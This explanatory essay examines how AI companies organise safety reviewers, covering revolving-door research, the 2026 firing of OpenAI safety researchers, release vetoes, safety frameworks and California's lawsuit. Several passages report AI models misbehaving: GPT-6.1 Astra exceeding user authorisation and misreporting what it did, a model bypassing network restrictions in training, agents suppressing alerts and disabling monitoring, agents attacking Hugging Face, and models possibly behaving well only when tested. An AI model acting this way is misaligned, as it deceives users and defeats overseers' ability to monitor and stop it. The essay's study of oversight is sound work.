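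In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia examined analysts who left a rating agency for a company they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings of that company with another agency's ratings over the same period. Suppose two agencies give a company the same rating, but a year after one agency's analyst starts thinking about working there, her rating is one step higher than the other agency's. An improvement in the company's safety wouldn't explain the difference by itself, because the other agency would have noticed it too.

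Cornaggia and colleagues found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers, but found no sign that the same analysts inflated their ratings of other companies. General optimism is therefore an unlikely explanation, though admiration for a particular company might lead an analyst both to rate it highly and to want to work there.

Kempf (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Job Rating Game*. She traced the careers of analysts at Moody's who had rated bundles of loans and other debts. Those who later joined investment banks had been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time. Analysts who want a bank to hire them have a reason to show their skill, and banks presumably prefer to hire good analysts. But the analysts who moved had not been more accurate on securities sold by the bank that later hired them.

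So both studies could be right. Reviewers who hope for a better job may work harder in general but go easier on the employer they want to join. The overall effect depends on how much of their work concerns that employer. Suppose Ben normally reports 50% of the serious problems in the systems he reviews. When he hopes for a new job, he reports 55%, but only 30% for the team he wants to join.

| Teams Ben reviews equally often | Average share of problems he reports |
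|---|---|
| 20, including the one he hopes to join | 53.8% |
| 5, including the one he hopes to join | 50% |
| 2, including the one he hopes to join | 42.5% |

A credit analyst may rate dozens of securities from many banks, but a reviewer inside an AI company may spend most of the year on one model. The leniency that Cornaggia and colleagues found would therefore do more damage inside an AI company. An outside evaluator who examines several companies is closer to the credit analyst's position, as long as she would be happy to work for any of them.

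*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses a large collection of published CVs to trace moves between American bank regulators and private employers. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, though even more people joined the agencies at those times. If banks rewarded lenient regulators with jobs, one would expect more regulators to leave when enforcement was weak.

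Lucca and colleagues thought this fitted a different explanation, called regulatory schooling. Banks pay for people who understand the rules, so regulators may have a reason to make the rules complicated. In an AI company, a reviewer could make herself valuable to developers by designing a process that only former reviewers can follow. But the study tracked flows of workers and didn't examine whether a particular regulator had been lenient with a particular bank.

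It also found that regulators lost more people to the private sector during economic booms, and that their staff, especially the better educated, were staying for shorter periods. An AI company could have the same trouble with its review unit. When investment is high and the company is training larger models, development teams can offer Ben more money at the time the company most needs him as a reviewer.

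### Ethics staff who depend on goodwill

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to describing Ana's daily work. It draws on interviews with 25 people whose jobs involved getting technology companies to consider ethics as they developed products. Their employers had often published principles for responsible AI, but the interviewees described a gap between those principles and what product teams did.

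The interviewees mostly couldn't order a product team to change anything, so they had to persuade it. They struggled to get the team's attention while it was working towards a launch. They also found it hard to quantify their results, although their companies judged people by numbers. A product manager could show that a feature had attracted 2% more users, while an ethics worker had no similar figure for the harm she had prevented.

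Frequent reorganisations made this worse. An ethics worker might spend months earning a team's trust, then have to start again when the company moved its members elsewhere. Because so much depended on personal relationships, people who raised ethical problems bore the risk themselves. Ali and colleagues found that this risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds.

Ali and colleagues interviewed only a small number of people, and those with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part. The study didn't compare integrated staff with separate staff. Also, a warning about a model that can hack banks may get more attention than one about unfair bias. Still, the study describes a mechanism that an organisation chart wouldn't show. If Ana needs the developers' goodwill to get anything done, she can use it up, so after objecting in March and April she may save her third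 objection for something worse.

Moving to a separate unit would make Ben's pay safer, but he would still need the developers' goodwill to learn what they know. He could rely on it less if the company gave him direct access to its records and required developers to reply to his objections in writing.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times, says that OpenAI then began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned several employees and asked three of them, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. According to the report, OpenAI suspected the three of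 telling Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, about the design of its models.

The security staff saw that some of the three had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October. The three published their letter of protest a week later.

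All of them had pressed for more caution. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't read. Korbak had argued inside OpenAI that METR needed more access for that investigation. Wang had signed a public call to slow down AI development. Some of their contact with Greenblatt was part of their work on the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni said OpenAI had also authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from it first.

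| Point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once | The official reasons were a pretext |
| Contact with outsiders | Signal wasn't an approved channel, but using it wasn't the only reason | They kept to their mandate and coordinated with board members and executives |
| Leaks | It suspected them of sharing model designs | None of them shared confidential information |
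| An executive's emails | It had no problem with Wang's access itself | OpenAI told Wang it was firing her for repeatedly opening them; she said she had asked it to end her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |
| Explanation | It generally keeps employment matters private | They never received one in writing |

OpenAI denied retaliation. In a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, its research leaders wrote that they had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. But ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no more specific reasons. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the mishandling of information went beyond the three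 researchers' work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment, and Greenblatt denied leaking anything to The Information.

In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with researchers elsewhere. According to thezvi, they also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their fear that OpenAI would use the firings as a "pretext" to back out of its partnerships. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, and it announced its programme of outside evaluations in November. Its list of employees whom Apollo may talk to is a clear rule, but it falls well short of the open dialogue the three asked for.

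Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell which account is right. The public doesn't know what information the three supposedly mishandled, who spoke to The Information, or whether OpenAI would have fired an engineer with no record of safety complaints for the same conduct. OpenAI could help settle the last question by letting an independent investigator compare how it treated the three with how it treated other employees who broke the same rules.

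The researchers had criticised OpenAI in public and kept their jobs. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so. This makes it less likely that OpenAI fired them just for speaking out, but working with auditors could have annoyed its leaders more than posting online. The lack of a written explanation is weak evidence of a pretext, because employers in California can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, and lawyers often advise employers to say little.

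OpenAI could have enforced its rules fairly and still mostly caught people who work with evaluators. Suppose every conversation with an outsider carries a 1% risk of breaking a vague rule. An engineer who has two such conversations a year has about a 2% chance of breaking the rule that year, while a safety researcher who has fifty has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If the company dismisses everyone who breaks the rule, it will lose many of the people who help outsiders understand its models, even if it has nothing against safety research.

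The dismissals matter for both integrated and outside review. The three people dismissed worked inside OpenAI's research organisation, and their jobs depended on its leaders. They had learned about plans for less readable models long before an outsider could have tested one. Two of them had also helped outside investigators, whose work suffers if employees are afraid to talk. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to raise safety concerns and to speak to third parties. Those colleagues haven't said so publicly, and nobody has measured how common the fear is.

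In an earlier, similar dispute, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. An employee deciding whether to call METR will probably remember both disputes, even though they don't prove that OpenAI retaliates against its critics.

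### Leaving in order to object

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its rules on dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He explained why he left in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

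Robinson objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appear. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that this approach starts from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, which use several layers of protection so that one human mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He also wanted new science that could show whether more capable models behave safely when nobody is looking. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* describes his worry that a model may recognise a test and behave well only until the test ends.

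OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators. It had done both with Astra that summer. Robinson's essay is one former employee's judgement, though he had seen an unusual number of launches up close. His complaint was mainly about pace and culture, so a different manager might not have changed his mind.

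Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this almost impossible because everything moved so fast. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how dissatisfied members of an organisation can either leave (exit) or complain and try to improve it (voice). When leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, depriving the organisation of its best critics.

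Suppose ten of a company's twenty reviewers are worried about its pace and ten are not. Six of the worried reviewers and two of the others resign. The share of worried reviewers falls from half to a third, although nobody has changed their mind. The company might then accurately report that a smaller share of its reviewers have concerns.

People in many roles have left AI companies in this way. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes a week in February when at least four senior people publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Resignations inform the public, and an essay in The Atlantic reaches far more people than an internal memo. But Robinson can no longer read the next model's test results, and his successor may have seen only one launch, compared with his twelve.

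### Protecting reviewers' careers

A board committee, or a review unit that reports to it, could decide reviewers' pay and promotions. This would help Ana more than moving her desk, because she could stay near the developers without needing their approval. The committee would have to gather its own evidence of her work, because if it copied the launch manager's rating, her pay and promotions would still depend on him.

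It would also need a better measure than the number of faults she finds, such as the accuracy of her forecasts. Before each launch, Ana could write down the chance that the model will cause a serious incident within six months. Her penalty would be the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, counting an incident as 1 and no incident as 0. Suppose she believes the chance is 10%.

| Ana's forecast | Penalty if there is an incident | Penalty if there isn't | Expected penalty |
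|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (reassuring) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.100 |
| 10% (honest) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.090 |
| 60% (alarmist) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.340 |

Ana does best by giving her honest view, and false alarms carry a large penalty. But because incidents are rare, false reassurance adds only a small penalty compared with honesty, which may not stop her from forecasting 0% if that would please her manager. The company also never learns whether a model it held back would have caused harm. So the board should use forecasts alongside other evidence, such as whether a second reviewer who repeats Ana's tests reaches the same verdict.

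Fixed terms would protect reviewers from dismissal for an unwelcome verdict. A company could appoint a reviewer for four years and let the board remove them only for serious misconduct. But OpenAI claims that the researchers it fired had broken its rules, so a promise to dismiss people only for good reason might not have saved them. Someone other than the reviewer's critics has to decide whether misconduct occurred. The board could require a written accusation, let the reviewer answer it, and have an outside lawyer look at the evidence. In urgent cases, the company could suspend the reviewer's access to secrets but keep paying them.

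Ben's fixed term will also end, and if his best option in his fourth year is a job with the developers, he may start trying to please them in his third. Companies could reduce this temptation by creating a senior career track that gives the most experienced reviewers the same pay and rank as leading researchers. Some engineering companies already promote technical experts without making them managers. A senior track would make Ben's job more attractive, but it would be expensive, and a reviewer who spent ten years away from building models might lose touch with how engineers train them. Occasional research projects with a team he doesn't review could keep his skills up to date.

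A waiting period would deal more directly with the leniency that Cornaggia and colleagues found. American law makes senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined. An AI company could make Ben wait a year before joining a team whose model he had reviewed, but let him join any other team immediately. He would keep most of the career prospects that may have encouraged Kempf's analysts to do good work. A ban on all development jobs would remove those prospects and put off good applicants.

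In a small company, there may be no other team to join. The company could then look back at Ben's work if he moved to one he had reviewed. Someone else would repeat a sample of his tests from the past year, as American rating agencies must review an analyst's recent ratings of a new employer. Ben would know about the check in advance, which might do more good than the check itself. The waiting period also matters in the other direction, since a developer who becomes a reviewer shouldn't start with the model she helped build. (Nuclear regulators move their resident inspectors for a similar reason.)

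Finally, reviewers need to be able to reach the board without asking their managers. In a 2024 letter that VentureBeat reprinted, current and former employees of AI companies called for an anonymous way to report risks to boards, regulators and independent experts. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes OpenAI's reply that it already had an anonymous hotline and a board-led safety committee. A hotline works for a simple tip, but a reviewer in a team of three can't stay anonymous if she describes a test that only her team runs.

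Speaking to the board doesn't help either if management can punish people for it. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, relays Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI's human resources department gave him an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. Balesni had discussed his proposal with a board member before OpenAI fired him, though nobody has shown that the conversation played any part in the decision. A company could schedule regular private meetings between reviewers and directors, so that asking for one wouldn't look like an accusation.

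California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large AI companies must also give them an anonymous way to report. But the law doesn't seem to protect ordinary technical conversations with an outside evaluator, which Korbak says got him into trouble. For those conversations, the company could put in writing whom a reviewer may talk to, about what and through which app, so that both sides could check the record if a dispute arose.

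## Who can stop a release

A company could give a safety reviewer a protected job, full access to its records and a direct line to the board, and still launch a model the reviewer had called unsafe. Whether the reviewer can stop the launch depends on what the company has to do when a reviewer objects.

### From advice to a veto

Suppose Ben concludes on 25 May that a model due out on 1 June gives dangerous help with pathogens. If he can only advise, he writes to the chief executive, who may launch anyway. If the launch needs Ben's signature, the company can't launch until he signs. If he has a veto that executives can override, the launch stops unless the chief executive overrules him. If the board has a veto, the directors can stop a launch the chief executive has approved.

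These powers also differ in what happens when a reviewer does nothing, perhaps because he is ill or has too much work.

| Authority | If Ben objects | If Ben does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Executives decide | The launch goes ahead |
| Required signature | The launch waits | The launch waits |
| Veto that executives can override | The launch waits unless the chief executive overrules him | The launch goes ahead |
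| Board veto | The launch goes ahead unless the directors stop it | The directors may never hear of the problem |

A required signature protects best against neglect, but only if the company can't find someone else to sign. The night before the Challenger launch, NASA wanted Morton Thiokol's recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so a vice president in Utah signed and faxed it.

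Letting the chief executive override a veto allows her to correct reviewers' mistakes, but it also allows her to ignore a true warning. In an earlier example, each reviewer wrongly objected to 10% of harmless models, and without an override, each of those objections would cancel a launch. The company could require her to send the board her written reasons before the launch, so that she would have to defend the decision if something went wrong.

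The value of a reviewer's independence depends partly on the reviewer's power. Ana reported 48% of serious problems and Ben reported 45%. If executives act on 40% of warnings, Ana stops 19.2% of the problems and Ben stops 18%, so moving a reviewer to a separate department makes little difference.

If Ana and Ben can each block a launch, the launch manager can no longer ask the chief executive to disregard Ana's warning. He has to get Ana to withdraw it, and he can put pressure on her because he writes her performance review. Ana sees 80% of serious problems. If the extra pressure cuts the share of these she reports from 60% to 35%, she stops 80% × 35% = 28% of all serious problems. Ben's manager has no stake in the launch, so Ben still reports 90% of the problems he sees and stops 50% × 90% = 45% of the total. A veto gives developers more reason to pressure the reviewer, which makes her independence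 more valuable. But in this invented case, even under pressure, Ana stops more problems with a veto than Ben does when he can only advise.

### How three companies decide

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), staff first run automated tests on a model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or needs deeper research. If it has crossed a threshold, a second report describes how the model could cause severe harm, what safeguards OpenAI plans and how well they work. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose others.

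At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release a model and can accept any remaining risk. The company's leaders choose the chair and members of its Safety Advisory Group. They can also decide without the group, so it can't block a launch by withholding its advice. The group has the final word only on whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model when that is unclear. It also has to try to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which may discourage it from recommending a long delay.

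The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision, but the executives don't have to wait for its approval before launching. If they overruled the group on a Friday and launched on Monday, the directors might learn of the disagreement only after the model was public.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 still refers to this procedure for how the company decides on launches. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had anticipated updating the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and it put GPT-6 Astra at that level on 1 September.

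In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections during research, internal use and release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, describes a "safety case" process that requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves well. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A strict safety case would shift the burden of proof to the developers, who would have to show that Ana's 40 unclear answers about pathogens weren't dangerous, instead of Ana having to show that they were, as she would under a veto. OpenAI expects the process to slow its releases.

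*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the release rules in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Staff reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made "the ultimate determination". The two then shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can choose some of Anthropic's directors, before a launch.

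The officer's duties included approving decisions about training and deployment, so those decisions required something like the officer's sign-off. But Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer was meant to take risks or to challenge those who did. In 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. He had a lot of power and knew the models well, but he wasn't separate from the people building them.

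Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with version 3, which removed the commitment to pause even if other companies carried on. Anthropic published its reasons for removing it. Without that commitment, a reviewer who wants a pause has to persuade the company that stopping alone is worthwhile.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has become less specific about who decides. Version 2.0 named three councils that might review a model, including the Responsibility and Safety Council, which gets the results of Google's assurance evaluations. Version 3.0, from September 2025, refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The same people may still make the decisions, but outsiders can't check whether the right body approved a launch if the framework doesn't name it.

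| Framework | Who assesses | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff run the tests, and the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | The chief executive or someone he designates | The board |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Staff write reports and collect feedback | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named; the board and the Trust hear of the decision before the launch |
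| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | Staff test the model and argue that it is safe | An "appropriate governance function" | Nobody named |

These versions also let a competitor's behaviour affect the standard. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another company has released an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. It must publicly admit the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other company. Anthropic's version 2.2 had a similar provision, and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 lets the company consider how much risk a launch would add to what competitors' models already pose. So an objection that Ben was right to make in April could fail in May because a rival had launched in between.

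### What twelve companies have promised

Stelling and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They used 65 criteria, most of them adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored how fully each framework addressed each criterion on a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). The criteria had different weights within four areas, including risk governance, and the four areas counted equally towards the total. Anthropic had the highest total, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

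Two of the governance criteria bear directly on who can stop a release: whether a board committee oversees risk, and whether internal auditors check how the company manages it.

| Company | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Risk governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 35% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 50% | 25% |
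| G42 | 10% or less | 25% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 12% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 10% | 16% |
| Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Nvidia | 10% or less | 0% | 7% to 23% |

OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, had the strongest board committees on paper. Their directors could stop a launch, but neither company promised an internal audit, so the directors had no auditors of their own to tell them when to stop one. Microsoft promised internal audits but no board committee dedicated to AI risk.

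Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Scores were much lower for giving someone the job of challenging that decision, with seven companies at 10% or less.

The scores measure published commitments, so they can't show how a company behaves. xAI promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A company could score well while ignoring its public rules, or badly because its strict rules are private. Companies also get credit for having a committee, whether or not it is any good. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, and they disclose that the nonprofit helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, so Anthropic's results may have changed since.

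### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra that it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

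Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Jain told the Journal the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Journal didn't identify. The model had improved in other respects. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got hard. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would carry on when it should have stopped to ask.

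OpenAI gave up a major launch the day before its annual developer conference. By then, it had merged its safety teams into research, so the people who ran the tests answered to an executive responsible for both safety and research. This is good evidence that integrated reviewers can stop a release.

The decision is weaker evidence that they can stop a release against opposition. The published accounts don't show whether any research leader wanted to launch the model, or whether Jain, the Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive made the decisive argument. If they all agreed, the decision didn't test anyone's authority.

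They may well have agreed, because these faults would also have made a bad product. A customer who asks an AI agent to tidy up some files won't be pleased if it deletes others and then says it didn't. But most customers would never notice the fault Ana found involving pathogens, so the sales team would have no reason of its own to want a delay.

The decision may instead have been a response to outside scrutiny. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and another of its models had accessed an Australian health database. On 25 September, three days before the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that a different model had bypassed its network restrictions during training. The UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Sam Altman had also just backed calls to slow AI development, which would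 have made it awkward to release a model that had done worse on safety tests.

But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, with its most dangerous abilities restricted, at the beginning of September, when the attack on Hugging Face was already public and the same executive was in charge of safety and research. So scrutiny didn't stop every release, and the test results probably made a difference. Still, the pressure had grown by the end of the month, and the same results might have led to a launch with a warning label in a quieter year.

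The September decision nearly rules out the view that integrated reviewers can never stop a launch, because that view makes the decision very unlikely. It hardly helps anyone choose between the view that they can stop a launch only when outsiders are watching and the view that they can do it at any time. To use invented numbers, if the decision had a 70% chance under the "only when watched" view and an 80% chance under the "at any time" view, someone who had thought the two equally likely would now give "at any time" about 53% of their combined probability, which is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7).

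A more informative case would be a launch cancelled at a quiet time, over a danger that customers wouldn't notice and some senior researchers were willing to accept. Outsiders may never hear of one, because a company has little reason to announce that it cancelled a model nobody was expecting. They are even less likely to hear about warnings the company overruled.

### Stopping a training run

Reviewers may also need to stop a model long before its release. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Glaese, the head of research and safety, telling reporters during the August pause that staff couldn't continue their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. She could say this because the researchers worked for her. A separate safety chief without authority over them would have had to ask someone like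 Glaese to give the order. But Glaese also has an interest in restarting the work, and a separate safety chief would have less reason to hurry.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September shows how long it can take to stop a run. On 20 September, a model that was supposed to work offline exploited a flaw in the network settings and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

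OpenAI has since built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The switch is part of the system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own way to shut a model down. This gives whoever controls the switch some technical independence from the researchers. But the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide, which may have accounted for much of the delay in September. A company could let any reviewer on duty stop a run and require a senior manager's approval to restart it. A false alarm would then waste some computing time, which usually costs much less than cancelling a launch.

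Warnings also have to reach people. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California cites the company's October report that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

### What laws and agreements require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring separate review. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code divides responsibility for serious risks into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, much like the three lines model.

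The Code presumes that a company has divided these duties properly if it assigns them as follows. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company handles risk. Executives who run research or products are responsible for managing the risks they create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and must not be responsible for research or product development. Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the whole system is adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

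An executive who runs both research and safety, as Glaese does, wouldn't fit the description of the monitoring executive. That doesn't put OpenAI in breach, because the Code allows other arrangements and OpenAI could give the monitoring role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer. For EU purposes, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks. The main decisions about training and launches are made elsewhere, so their oversight will depend on how much they learn about those decisions and how early.

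The Code allows a company to go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable, but the company itself decides whether they are. It calls for independent people to watch that decision but doesn't give them a veto.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These will come too late to stop most releases, but they could reveal that executives had released models before the reviewers finished their reports. The prospect of explaining that to an auditor might make executives wait for the reports before future releases.

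California requires large AI companies to publish their safety frameworks, and a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This lets the state enforce the companies' commitments, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the chief executive to ignore the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so doing so would not have been a violation. A company that gave its reviewers a binding veto would take on a legal risk that its competitors could avoid by keeping their reviewers' decisions non-binding.

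The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, and that its programme of outside evaluators supports this commitment. An assessment can reveal a weak control to the public but can't force OpenAI to fix it before the next launch.

### California's lawsuit

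California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His office says the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta blames a company culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

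California claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. It also claims that OpenAI's conduct was a public nuisance, which in California means a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

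OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident, including independent ones, and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims. Proving them all would show that oversight failed, but not that separate reviewers would have prevented the attack, since they might have approved the same tests.

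The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though the state could count violations in other ways. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, but they would have to obey a judge or appeal. If the state asked for it and the judge agreed, the order could require someone outside the research organisation to approve dangerous tests. But a full trial could take years, and OpenAI will probably release many more models before it ends.
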